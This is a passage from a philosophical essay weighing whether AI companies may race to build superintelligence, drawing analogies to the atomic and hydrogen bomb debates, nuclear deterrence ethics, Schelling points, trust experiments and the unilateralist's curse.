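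The company should also be fairly sure of its numbers. Philosophers usually stipulate that torture will reveal where the bomb is. Real interrogators don't know this, and a company doesn't know how dangerous its system is or how much it makes its rivals hurry. Since a modest error in either figure can eliminate the benefit, the company should be able to show a benefit even on estimates that an informed critic would accept.

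Finally, an AI company should have tried the alternatives first. A may not torture B if A could find the bomb by searching the building. The company's alternatives include agreements with rivals, laws that slow everyone down and public warnings. It should try these even if they would probably fail, because its own efforts might make them more likely to succeed. Walzer's view of the bombing also suggests that the company should stop when the emergency is over, so it should say beforehand what would count as the end of the emergency.

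### The atmosphere and the German bomb

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could claim a supreme emergency as plausibly as anyone, since many joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might set off a reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, later recalled thinking it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race. According to an interview published in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million.

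Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, worked out that it could not happen, and disputed that anyone had arrived at such a probability. Bethe (1950) explained the reason simply in *The Hydrogen Bomb*. A star can keep burning only because it is so large that heat takes thousands of years to escape from its center. Even Jupiter is too small for this, and on Earth the heat would escape much faster than the reaction could produce it.

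Whatever its origin, three in a million is a strict limit. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths, far fewer than the war was causing. Compton was apparently willing to lose to Hitler rather than accept that risk. That makes sense if you think people might eventually recover from a Nazi victory but could never recover from extinction. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large as Compton's limit.

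An AI company says that its rivals may cause the same catastrophe it risks causing, whereas nobody thought the Germans would burn the atmosphere if the Americans didn't. But even if the Germans had been about to test a bomb more likely to ignite the atmosphere than the American one, it is hard to see how racing to explode the American bomb first would have helped, unless the explosion somehow stopped the German test.

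According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get an atomic bomb, but apparently made no great effort to alert the Americans. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. He left after hearing in late 1944 that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. He spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

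Most of Rotblat's colleagues had started for much the same reason, and stayed. By then some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and others thought it might end the war with Japan. These weren't necessarily bad reasons, but they weren't why people had joined. Someone who joins an AI company only because a reckless rival may build the technology first could learn from Rotblat to check from time to time whether that rival is still competing.

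### The hydrogen bomb

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to respond by building the hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who met for two days at the end of October. They thought an energetic effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and because its fuel was cheap, only the difficulty of delivering it would limit its power.

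None of the eight members present wanted an all-out effort to build the super. They weren't pacifists, and in the same report they recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons. But six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the super "might become a weapon of genocide", and concluded: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that an American program would not deter them, and that if the Russians used a super, the United States could respond about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that the United States could set an example by holding back, and so limit the totality of war.

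The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, used stronger language. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to tell the world that it was "wrong on fundamental ethical principles" to start developing it. They also wanted him to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, and that it could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

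Fermi and Rabi seem to have wanted a conditional American commitment not to pursue the hydrogen bomb, rather than an absolute one. The General Advisory Committee's report says that some members wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response, and the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that these were Fermi and Rabi. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* instead describes them as wanting the United States never to pursue the weapon, whatever the Soviets might do. Fermi later testified that one should "try to outlaw the thing before it was born", in a hearing reproduced in Polenberg (2002), *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*.

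The two who called the bomb evil made a conditional offer, while the six who weighed its dangers against its military advantages wanted to refuse it unconditionally. Pace's position has something in common with that of the six. People can favor a firm rule because they think it will have the best results, and even those who think something is evil may want to know what the other side will do.

The commissioners split three to two. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), the chairman's November memorandum to Truman, David Lilienthal and two colleagues advised against building the bomb. Gordon Dean objected that renouncing it would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet government secretly about international controls, and to go ahead with the bomb only if this failed or did not look possible soon. Henry Smyth, one of the three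 opponents, pointed out that a decision not to build is easier to reverse than a decision to build at full speed.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued more bluntly for building the bomb. He thought it unwise to renounce any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have, and he thought "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give one up on moral grounds. If the United States held back alone, the Soviet Union might well become the only country with the bomb. This is the second step of the risk-reduction argument, that others will build it anyway.

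Truman agreed with Strauss. On January 31, 1950, he told Lilienthal that he had directed the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and would publicly announce that the work was under way (Truman 1950). He did not first ask the Soviet Union for a pledge. The United States exploded its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. In March 1954 it tested a 15-megaton device, about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima and more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected. In 1953 the Soviet Union tested a much smaller weapon that used some fusion, and it tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

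Strauss was probably right about the Soviet Union. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, a Soviet team was already studying whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible in June 1948, more than a year before the American debate. Andrei Sakharov, a member of the team who became the chief designer of the Soviet bomb, later thought that his government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

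But it doesn't follow that Truman was right to go ahead. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the decision a quarter of a century later in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and concluded that the committee's advice had been basically correct. If the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had still tested its first true hydrogen bomb on the same day in 1955, the Americans would have had a very large stock of atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design tested in 1952, and so could have deterred an attack. Without an American program to react to, the Soviet one might also have taken longer, perhaps long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously, to reach an agreement. York thought this much less likely than not, but well worth trying for when the risk was so small.

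According to this argument, others would probably build the bomb, but America's taking part did not make the world safer. Bethe made part of this argument in 1950, when he warned Americans not to assume that Soviet decisions were independent of their own. He argued that the American decision showed the Soviets that the United States thought the bomb feasible, and "may well have caused them to make the same decision".

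The opponents soon relented. In 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a hydrogen bomb design that would clearly work. Oppenheimer then dropped his opposition, largely because he thought a Soviet bomb inevitable, according to Milestone Documents. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, a lawyer reminded him of the words "never be produced". In testimony printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had made clear to the commission that this could not be "an unqualified and permanent opposition". Bethe had called the use of the bomb mass slaughter, but he went on to play an important part in developing it, according to the introduction to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe’s Interview* (1982).

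The American program did badly by the conditions a threshold deontologist should set. The benefit was doubtful, because the country already had a deterrent. Nobody had tried the obvious alternative, which even Dean and Strauss wanted to try first, and the country would have lost little by waiting. An AI company could reply that it has no deterrent comparable to America's atomic bombs if a rival builds superintelligence first. This is a fair reply, but the company must then explain how its own superintelligence would protect anyone from the rival's.

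### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, the moral question was whether they could justify keeping them. Bethe thought the only valid reason for America to have the weapon was to deter the Russians from using theirs, and he joined eleven other physicists in calling for a promise never to use it first. But deterrence requires a country to threaten something dreadful. If the Soviet Union had destroyed New York, destroying Moscow in return would have killed millions of people who had no part in the decision, without undoing the attack.

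In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. It can't bluff, because spies or leaks would give it away. If the attack came, retaliation would be plainly wrong, since it would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to wipe out the human race. But if the nation sincerely intends to retaliate, the attack will very probably never come. Kavka concludes that it can be right to intend to do what it would be wrong to do.

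This contradicts a principle that most of us accept without noticing, that it is wrong to intend a wrongful act. If I intend to kill my neighbor the next time he insults me, I am already doing something wrong, even if he never insults me again. Kavka replies that we normally judge an intention by the act it leads to because usually nothing else about it matters. A deterrent intention is unusual because it has effects of its own, and if it works, the occasion for carrying it out never arises.

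To reach this conclusion, Kavka assumes that when enough is at stake, we should do whatever has the best expected results. He restricts the assumption to cases where the aim is to prevent a disaster that would also involve serious injustice. To satisfy absolutists, he adds that there must be at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Deterrence can meet this condition if the threat is very likely to work, since a threat that works is never carried out. It is much less clear that an AI company can meet it, because a company that succeeds has built the system that might kill everyone.

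Kavka's second paradox is that a good and rational leader may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, because such a leader knows there would be conclusive reasons not to do it. Kavka calls this person "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A country that wants a credible deterrent may therefore need leaders who are less good or less rational. A careful AI company could face a milder version of this problem. To stay near the front of the race, it may have to hire and promote people who care about winning, and they may later be the wrong people to decide whether to stop.

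Several Catholic philosophers rejected Kavka's conclusion. Germain Grisez (1982), in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, argued that deterrence is wrong because it involves the intent to kill innocent people, not because of the weapons or the risk. A terrorist who will blow up a building if the authorities refuse his demands has a murderer's will, even if he hopes they give in. Grisez's position was "Better anything than mortal sin," not that it is better to be red than dead.

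Grisez made the case at length with John Finnis and Joseph Boyle in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). Hanink's *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To* quotes their principle that "one may not intend what one may not do". They compare deterrence to a bank robber who takes a hostage and will shoot her if the guards attack. He threatens her so that he won't have to shoot her, but he is still doing something terrible.

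Finnis, Boyle and Grisez considered several moral defences of nuclear deterrence. A president might secretly be bluffing, but deterrence would still depend on thousands of people, including submarine crews, who are ready to fire when ordered. A country could threaten only military targets, but the American government estimated that an attack on Soviet forces and economic targets would quickly kill between 55 and 110 million people. Anthony Kenny had asked in *The Logic of Deterrence* whether any use of nuclear weapons was both justifiable and extensive enough to deter. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought none was, and that the West should give up its deterrent at once, whatever the Soviet Union did.

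They were unusually candid about the consequences of disarmament. They expected the Soviet Union to dominate a disarmed West, leaving it at best like Finland, which deferred to Moscow in its foreign policy, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. Critics thought this too pessimistic. Bishop (1988), in *The Crime of Deterrence*, admired the book but called its assumptions about Soviet aims "bizarre". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that the Soviet Union could hardly manage Poland, let alone Western Europe, and might itself collapse, as it did a few years later. The reviewer also suggested that simply having the weapons might deter an attack, since nobody could be sure what their owners would do with them. If so, a country could keep its weapons without intending to fire them, and the objection to murderous intent would be much weaker.

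This argument rests on a nuclear power's intention to kill millions of people if deterrence fails, even though it expects that it won't have to. It doesn't apply to AI companies, which think they may kill people but don't intend to under any circumstances. Grisez said explicitly that his objection went beyond the riskiness of the policy. So a person could accept everything he says about deterrence and have no view on whether to build superintelligence, and Pace's rule needs a different justification.

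The Catholic Church was more lenient at first. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence "may still be judged morally acceptable" as a step toward disarmament, not as an end in itself. The American bishops took much the same position in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*. They condemned any intention to kill the innocent, but accepted deterrence on the strict condition that the country sought only enough weapons to deter and kept working toward disarmament. Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No* reports that Joseph Bernardin, who chaired the drafting committee, set a ground rule at the start that it would not support unilateral disarmament under any circumstances.

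Grisez thought the bishops' temporary acceptance of deterrence was incoherent, because you can't tolerate your own wrongdoing while you wait for someone else to stop theirs. If deterrence doesn't involve an intention to murder, though, the bishops' position is a reasonable example of a conditional exception. Its weakness was that nobody had said how long the nuclear powers could take to disarm. They cut their stockpiles greatly after the Cold War, but kept relying on deterrence and building new weapons. In 2017, more than thirty years after the Church had accepted deterrence as a temporary measure, Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as their use, and in Hiroshima two years later he called possessing them immoral.

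### Disarming alone

Nanda raised nuclear weapons as a counterexample to Pace's rule. A country that keeps them risks a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail around the world. A false alarm could be enough to start one. Nanda favored mutual disarmament and thought each country should promise on its own not to strike first, but Pace's rule seemed to require countries to disarm alone, which Nanda opposed. Nanda asked whether Pace agreed and, if not, what the difference was.

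Pace was unsure what to propose if nuclear winter were a serious threat to human existence, but found it plausible that "the ethical thing would be to unilaterally disarm". At the very least, Pace thought, a country in that position should campaign openly and aggressively for everyone to disarm. Pace didn't look for a difference between nuclear weapons and AI, and added that an AI company that openly campaigned to make developing AI illegal might be acting quite ethically.

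This is consistent, but Pace may have conceded more than necessary. Nanda's example is about keeping a weapon that one's enemies already have, while Pace's rule is about building something that nobody has yet. The closer comparison is the 1949 debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the people who wanted to hold back had a good case even on consequentialist grounds. One can think that the United States should not have built the hydrogen bomb and also should not have scrapped its arsenal in 1985, when the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads.

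Nuclear weapons also differ from superintelligence in that they can be useful without being detonated. A hydrogen bomb can sit in a silo for fifty years and deter an attack the whole time, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A company has to run a superintelligence to get any benefit from it, and if the company has failed to make it safe, the catastrophe may begin when the company switches it on.

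Strauss told Truman that the danger of the hydrogen bomb "does not reside in its physical nature but in human behavior." He was right in that a bomb has no plans of its own. Superintelligence poses two dangers, which people who defend the race often confuse. A rival might build an obedient system and use it to dominate everyone else. This is much like the monopoly that Dean feared, and a company or country with its own obedient system could perhaps deter the rival. Or the rival might lose control of its system, in which case deterrence wouldn't help, because the rival didn't choose the disaster and would die in it too.

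An agreement not to build extinction-level AI ought to be easier to reach than one on hydrogen bombs was with the Soviet Union, because nobody gains from being the first to build a machine that kills its builder, while Stalin could hope to gain from being the only one with hydrogen bombs. But a rival may not believe that its machine will do this, and each developer thinks itself more careful than the others. Cheating may also be harder to detect. Fermi and Rabi could count on detecting a hydrogen bomb test from far away, but training an AI causes no explosion, so other countries would have to monitor chips and data centers.

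The answer to Nanda's question is that a country that disarms alone gives up its protection from attack, whereas an unfinished superintelligence does not protect an AI company's employees or anyone else. A company that stops alone does give up its revenue and its influence over the industry, which may be worth a great deal. But someone can defend nuclear deterrence and still think that a company should leave the race.

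## Rules that people can converge on

The nuclear powers have never signed a treaty forbidding the use of nuclear weapons in war, but none of them has used one since 1945, even in wars they were losing. Pace thinks AI developers could keep to a similar rule against building an extinction machine, and defends the rule by the results of following it. This defense can succeed even if building the machine isn't much like murder, but only if people can recognize the rule without long negotiation and do better by following it than by judging each case for themselves.

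### "No gas" and "some gas"

A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without agreeing on it beforehand, because it stands out to all of them. It is named after the American economist Thomas Schelling, who described such points in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960. Suppose a couple lose each other in a department store and cannot contact each other. Each wants to go where the other will go, but that depends on where the other expects them to go. A conspicuous sign telling separated customers to meet at the information booth solves the problem, even if the booth is inconvenient for both.

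In a later edition of the book, Schelling (1980) argues that such points matter even when people can talk. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, but one who drops to 49% will seem ready to keep retreating. Someone defending 50% can at least ask, "If not here, where?", even though there may be no deep reason to stop at that number.

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas in battle. Some partial limits, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defense or only after a warning, might have been fairer, but enemies could hardly have settled in the middle of a war how much gas each limit allowed, where and in what circumstances. "No gas" was simple enough for each side to guess that the other would think of it too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed gas, but in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *A restrained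 war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, Schelling says that it only gave the two sides an agreement they could keep if they chose to, which each did for fear of the other's gas.

The United States likewise fought the Korean War without atomic weapons. Schelling thinks a limit on the size of the bombs or on their targets would have been much harder to hold to, because no particular size or target is obvious enough. Unspoken limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. People also have a reason to respect such a limit even when it puts them at a disadvantage, because if they break it, they may not find another in time.

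"Build superintelligence only if you are more careful than your rivals" is like Schelling's "some gas" rule, because each developer has to judge how careful it is and the others can't check. "Don't build it" is much simpler. That rule is unfair to a developer that really is more careful, but Schelling warns that when people can't communicate fully, the only rule they can all find may discriminate against somebody.

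### Why nobody has used the bomb

The smallest nuclear weapons are hardly more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, yet only the conventional bombs are considered acceptable to use. Schelling's explanation was that people everywhere think of nuclear weapons as different and expect everyone else to do so. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to get rid of this taboo, but by 1964 President Johnson was telling voters that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon. Each year without a nuclear attack made it a bigger step to launch one. Athenarium quotes Schelling calling this tradition "an asset to be treasured" and warning that it might not survive.

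The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), puts more weight on morality. She argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why nuclear weapons haven't been used, because the United States also refrained from using them against North Vietnam and Iraq, which had none. In her account, protest movements and countries without nuclear weapons worked for decades to make using them shameful, and American leaders came to feel that a civilized country doesn't use such weapons.

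Both explanations suit Pace, who wants a line that is easy to see and that people would be ashamed to cross. But the shame may be weak. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that a clear majority of Americans they surveyed would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers.

The nuclear example also has a serious weakness as a model for AI, because the taboo covers using the bomb and not building it. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fermi and Rabi wanted to prohibit the hydrogen bomb before it existed, and they failed. A prohibition on superintelligence has to come before anyone builds it, since it may be too late once somebody switches it on. It also has to come without a disaster like Hiroshima to show everyone the danger.

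Scientists have kept to some lines of this earlier kind. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although a team in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996. That is mildly encouraging, but this line was probably easier to keep because no company expected to make a trillion dollars from cloning people.

### The line people would name afterwards

In the LessWrong thread, Pace called racing toward a likely extinction-level event "a pretty schelling place" for a moral line, and illustrated the idea with Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022 after customers' money had gone to his trading firm. Pace imagined that Bankman-Fried, looking back for his mistake, would think about how he had handled particular deals or a rival exchange, while Pace would say that Bankman-Fried should not have taken the customers' deposits. Pace expected that after an AI catastrophe, people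 who think this way would discuss how the United States should have handled China, or how Amodei should have handled Washington, while Pace would say that nobody should have raced to build the technology.

Looking back in this way is useful because it directs attention to a decision that someone controlled and could have recognized as wrong at the time. Bankman-Fried could know that the money belonged to his customers without forecasting the cryptocurrency market. But the test considers only cases that end in disaster. If a careful company builds the technology first and everyone survives, people may later be grateful that it ignored Pace. A fairer test is to ask where people would draw the line now, before they know the outcome.

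Predicting where people will draw the line, as Pace does, can also influence where they draw it. Schelling describes two parachutists in a plane. Just before the plane fails, one idly remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. If they then jump and lose each other, both will go to the hill, even if the other man thinks it is a stupid place to meet. A proposal can become the obvious choice just because everyone has heard it and nobody has made another. People who keep saying "don't build it" may therefore be helping to create the line they describe.

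### Reasons to distrust your own calculation

An obvious line is no use if people should cross it whenever their calculations favor doing so. Pace's first reason for not trusting these calculations is that nobody can predict the knock-on effects of breaking a rule.

Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, reaches a similar view after three years of working on alignment at OpenAI. He points out that people could plausibly argue that joining the Manhattan Project, and later dropping the bombs on Japan, would prevent something worse. He prefers principles that hold up in many possible situations, "including worlds in which you are wrong". One is to avoid imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough. Benefits ten times as large might be, if you were confident that your estimates weren't off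 by a factor of ten. The careful company in the earlier example removes only twice as much risk as it adds.

Errors in such calculations are more worrying if they tend to favor one conclusion. In a series of blog posts in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, argued that they mostly favor taking power. He imagined a young revolutionary who sincerely believes that his tribe's leaders are corrupt and that he would rule better. Once in charge, he finds reasons to help himself and his friends. Yudkowsky thought evolution had favored people like this, because someone who honestly believes he is seizing power for the common good is more convincing than someone who is pretending.

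Yudkowsky concluded that people should not cheat to gain power, even when it seems that doing so would benefit the tribe. He considered this a consequentialist rule for people who know that their brains are "corrupted hardware". When critics asked him to suppose that killing one person would certainly save five, he replied that a human can't know that. He accepted that an artificial mind without corrupted hardware might be right to kill the one.

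The argument seems to fit AI companies well. If a founder concludes that the world will be safer if his company builds superintelligence first, acting on that conclusion will also make him rich and powerful. Saunders adds that people who have spent years making a system safe find it hard to think critically about what might still go wrong with it. He recalls that a draft of OpenAI's safety framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included systems that could kill millions. The draft left open whether the company would release such a system. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues pressed the company to promise not to release a system until its risk was below that level, and OpenAI made that promise.

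Some invented numbers show how much self-deception matters. Suppose that only one in ten companies that could join the race would lower the risk by doing so. Those companies always recognize this, and half of the others wrongly convince themselves that they would lower it too. Out of a hundred companies, 55 will believe that they would lower the risk, and only ten of them will be right. If half of all companies would lower the risk, 75 will believe that they would, and 50 will be right. A company's belief that it would lower the risk is therefore weak evidence unless many such companies would, which its critics doubt.

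In Nanda's version of the risk-reduction argument, people should correct for their biases before they decide. This is good advice, but the same biases will affect their estimate of how much to correct. Refusing to build can be self-serving too, since it lets people feel innocent and wins them praise on some forums. But the financial rewards for building can be far larger, so it seems fair to be more suspicious of the argument for building.

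### Whom people trust

The remaining reason for keeping to a rule is that other people can rely on those who do. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains the worry that you can't trust consequentialists, because someone willing to break a rule in some circumstances might decide to break it when dealing with you.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, tested whether people think this way. In their basic experiment, participants read about a runaway train that will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. They learned that another person had said pushing him was either right, because five lives are better than one, or wrong, because killing people is just wrong. They then played a trust game with this person, in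 which an investor decides how much of a small sum to hand to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner decides how much to give back.

In the version with real money and 144 participants, investors gave 59% of their money to a partner who had refused to push the stranger, and 40% to one who would have pushed him. 74% said they would rather play with the one who refused. The result was weaker but still clear when the stranger fell through a trapdoor instead of being pushed, so the preference wasn't just a dislike of shoving people.

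The preference disappeared when the choice was to divert the train onto a side track with one worker on it. In an experiment with 740 people, 70% preferred the partner who refused to kill in the footbridge case, but 64% preferred the partner who was willing to divert the train. In another case, a wounded soldier in a trap begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. Investors gave 64% of their money to a partner who would kill the soldier out of mercy, and 51% to one who said killing was always wrong. Everett and colleagues concluded that people want partners who respect others and don't use them, rather than partners who follow rules no matter what.

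Later studies have mostly confirmed the footbridge result. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists a successful replication by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. In *The Effect of Moral Judgment on Bystander Cooperation Behavior*, Xu, Lai and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 159 people in China, who entrusted an average of 6.89 of ten tokens to a partner who refused to push and 3.73 to one who would push. *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis*, a 2021 study of 23,929 people in 22 countries, found that participants had less trust in leaders who endorsed harming some people to save others during the pandemic. But they had more trust in leaders who wanted to help everyone impartially, which is also a consequentialist idea.

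However, the people who refuse to kill may not deserve the extra trust. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) measured how much money partners returned to investors. Partners who would not drop the stranger through the trapdoor returned 33.2% of the money, compared with 34.4% for those who would. Only 72 people played this role, so the study could have missed a small difference, but it found no sign of the large one that investors expect.

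Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, cast doubt on the effect itself. Their 930 participants considered variations on a case in which a doctor can save several patients from a gas leak by venting the gas into a room with one soldier. Participants trusted people who shared their view on whether to sacrifice the soldier. Most favored the sacrifice, so people who endorsed it were trusted more overall. Bostyn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found more trust in people who refuse because they used cases in which most participants would also refuse.

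These studies therefore give Pace less support than they first appear to. In the footbridge case, the plan depends on the victim's body, whereas a careful AI company doesn't need anyone to die. Participants also played for cents and judged strangers by their answers to a puzzle. An experiment closer to Pace's point would test whether people distrust someone for calculating at all. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* reports that people who help without checking what it will cost them seem more trustworthy, but people who punish this way don't. This gives some support for making firm commitments, but not for firmly condemning others.

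A better argument for Pace's rule is that a company's rivals can often find out whether it is training a more powerful system, but not whether it sincerely and correctly believes that doing so lowers the risk. If a company promises to stop unless its calculations favor going on, its rivals learn almost nothing about what it will do. They could learn more from Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, but the company later recalculated and withdrew it.

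### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each developer decide whether to proceed would be a problem even if they were all honest and unbiased. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people can each carry out a project that affects all of them, and each goes ahead if they estimate that it would do more good than harm. Whether the project happens then depends on the most optimistic person. The more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one is much too optimistic.

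If a project is harmful, and five developers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The table compares this with the chance under a rule that nobody may proceed unless most of them judge the project good.

| Number of developers | Harmful project proceeds if one is enough | Harmful project proceeds if it takes a majority |
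|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 10% |
| 5 | 67% | 6% |
| 9 | 87% | 2% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, or hold back unless the group as a whole would approve. If the others have all held back so far, someone who can't consult them can still infer that they probably know something discouraging. Requiring a majority will sometimes stop a good project, but if each of five developers has an 80% chance of recognizing a good project, a majority will approve it 94% of the time. Giving each one a veto would stop far more good projects, because all five would agree only 33% of the time.

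Nuclear physics provides an early example. In February 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, asked colleagues not to publish experiments on whether splitting uranium releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway, and the others soon gave up on secrecy.

The curse applies to starting a race, when nothing happens if everyone holds back, but it describes a race already under way less well. If four companies are already building superintelligence, a fifth can't prevent it by staying out, so the question is whether its entry makes things better or worse. Developers' errors also aren't independent, because developers read the same research and hire each other's staff. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance that at least one proceeds would be 20% no matter how many there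 were.

In the thread, Nanda said that anyone pushing hard to build frontier AI would be highly reckless if they were the only one who could cause extinction, because they could eliminate the risk by stopping. Anthropic can't eliminate the risk by stopping, so Nanda wanted it to do whatever lowers the risk most.

This puts nearly all the blame on whoever started the race, and it is hard to say who that was. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI later that year. Several OpenAI employees who worried about its approach to safety left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Each company could say that the race had begun before it joined. One developer's mistake can give the next a respectable reason to join, and this can produce a race that none of them would have chosen.

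The curse also applies to new steps within a race. The first company to let an AI system run its own research without human control may prompt the rest to follow, as OpenAI's o1 did with reasoning models. A company considering such a step is in much the same position as Joliot-Curie, and it should not rely on its own favorable estimate alone.

### Which rule has the best results?

Nanda's main objection was that this only changes the dispute from which act has the best results to which rule does. That is true, and Pace needs to argue for this particular rule. Saunders distrusts individual calculation about as much as Pace does, but proposes rules for how to race, which a company could follow and still build superintelligence. These would require developers to write down in advance when they would stop, check that their rivals are actually close behind, and seriously attempt alternatives such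 as diplomacy.

But some arguments for building are harder to use when the question is which rule all developers should accept. A company can cite its own good character when deciding whether to build, but its rivals will apply any shared rule with the same confidence in themselves. If the rule lets each developer build when it sincerely believes that this lowers the risk, all of them could end up building, whereas none will if they all accept a prohibition. The simple prohibition is therefore clearly better if nearly everyone accepts it. The next section takes up the harder problem of what to do when they don't.

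#### Rules made for ordinary life

Nanda also doubted that rules learned in ordinary conditions would work for doomsday machines. Pace replied that people often draw sensible lines in new situations. Web forums are only a few decades old, and their users already agree that it is wrong to invent supporters or publish someone's home address.

Forums are a weak example, because their users could try things, see what went badly and start again. Nobody can learn from experience that a certain way of building superintelligence causes extinction. But a company has no such experience to base its calculations on either. In a situation nobody has faced before, we should trust both our rules and our forecasts less, and it isn't obvious which we should discount more, although the pull of money and power is familiar.

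#### Where the line falls

Nanda's objection about vagueness is more troublesome. Many things besides building AI may bring superintelligence closer, and Nanda thought that LessWrong and Anthropic might differ only in scale. The field's history partly supports this. Safety researchers helped develop a way to train AI on people's ratings of its answers, which later made ChatGPT useful enough to set off a commercial boom. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for many years, had done more than anyone to accelerate it, partly by getting people interested.

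People therefore couldn't converge on a rule against doing anything that might speed up AI. It would be like a rule permitting "some gas", because everyone would have to estimate how much each blog post contributes. Defenders of the prohibition can reply that it covers only building the machine, just as a ban on using gas doesn't forbid teaching chemistry, and that other acts should be judged by their effects.

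This answers the point about warnings, but it is still unclear when a company has begun to build the machine. *The Strategy of Conflict* recounts that, in the years just after the first atomic bomb, some journalists speculated that the atmosphere could survive only a certain number of nuclear explosions, and that the next would destroy it. Somebody suggested that if scientists could work out the fatal number, *n*, governments might openly explode *n* − 1 bombs so that nobody would dare use another. AI developers don't know which model would be the fatal one. Each new model is somewhat more capable than the last, and a company can always say that this one isn't the extinction machine.

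Lawmakers could choose a line even if no natural one exists. Pace mentioned a ban on training runs above a particular size. The European Union's AI Act already applies stricter duties to models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Nothing special happens at either number, but both are round and well known, much as the 38th parallel was a natural place to divide Korea although it was only a line on the map. Such a limit would need regular revision because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

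Without such a limit, the prohibition clearly rules out building superintelligence, but it leaves unclear whether a company may release next year's model. This uncertainty doesn't excuse a company that announces it is trying to build superintelligence and believes that doing so may kill everyone, because the prohibition also applies to a company's aims.

#### The exception for disasters

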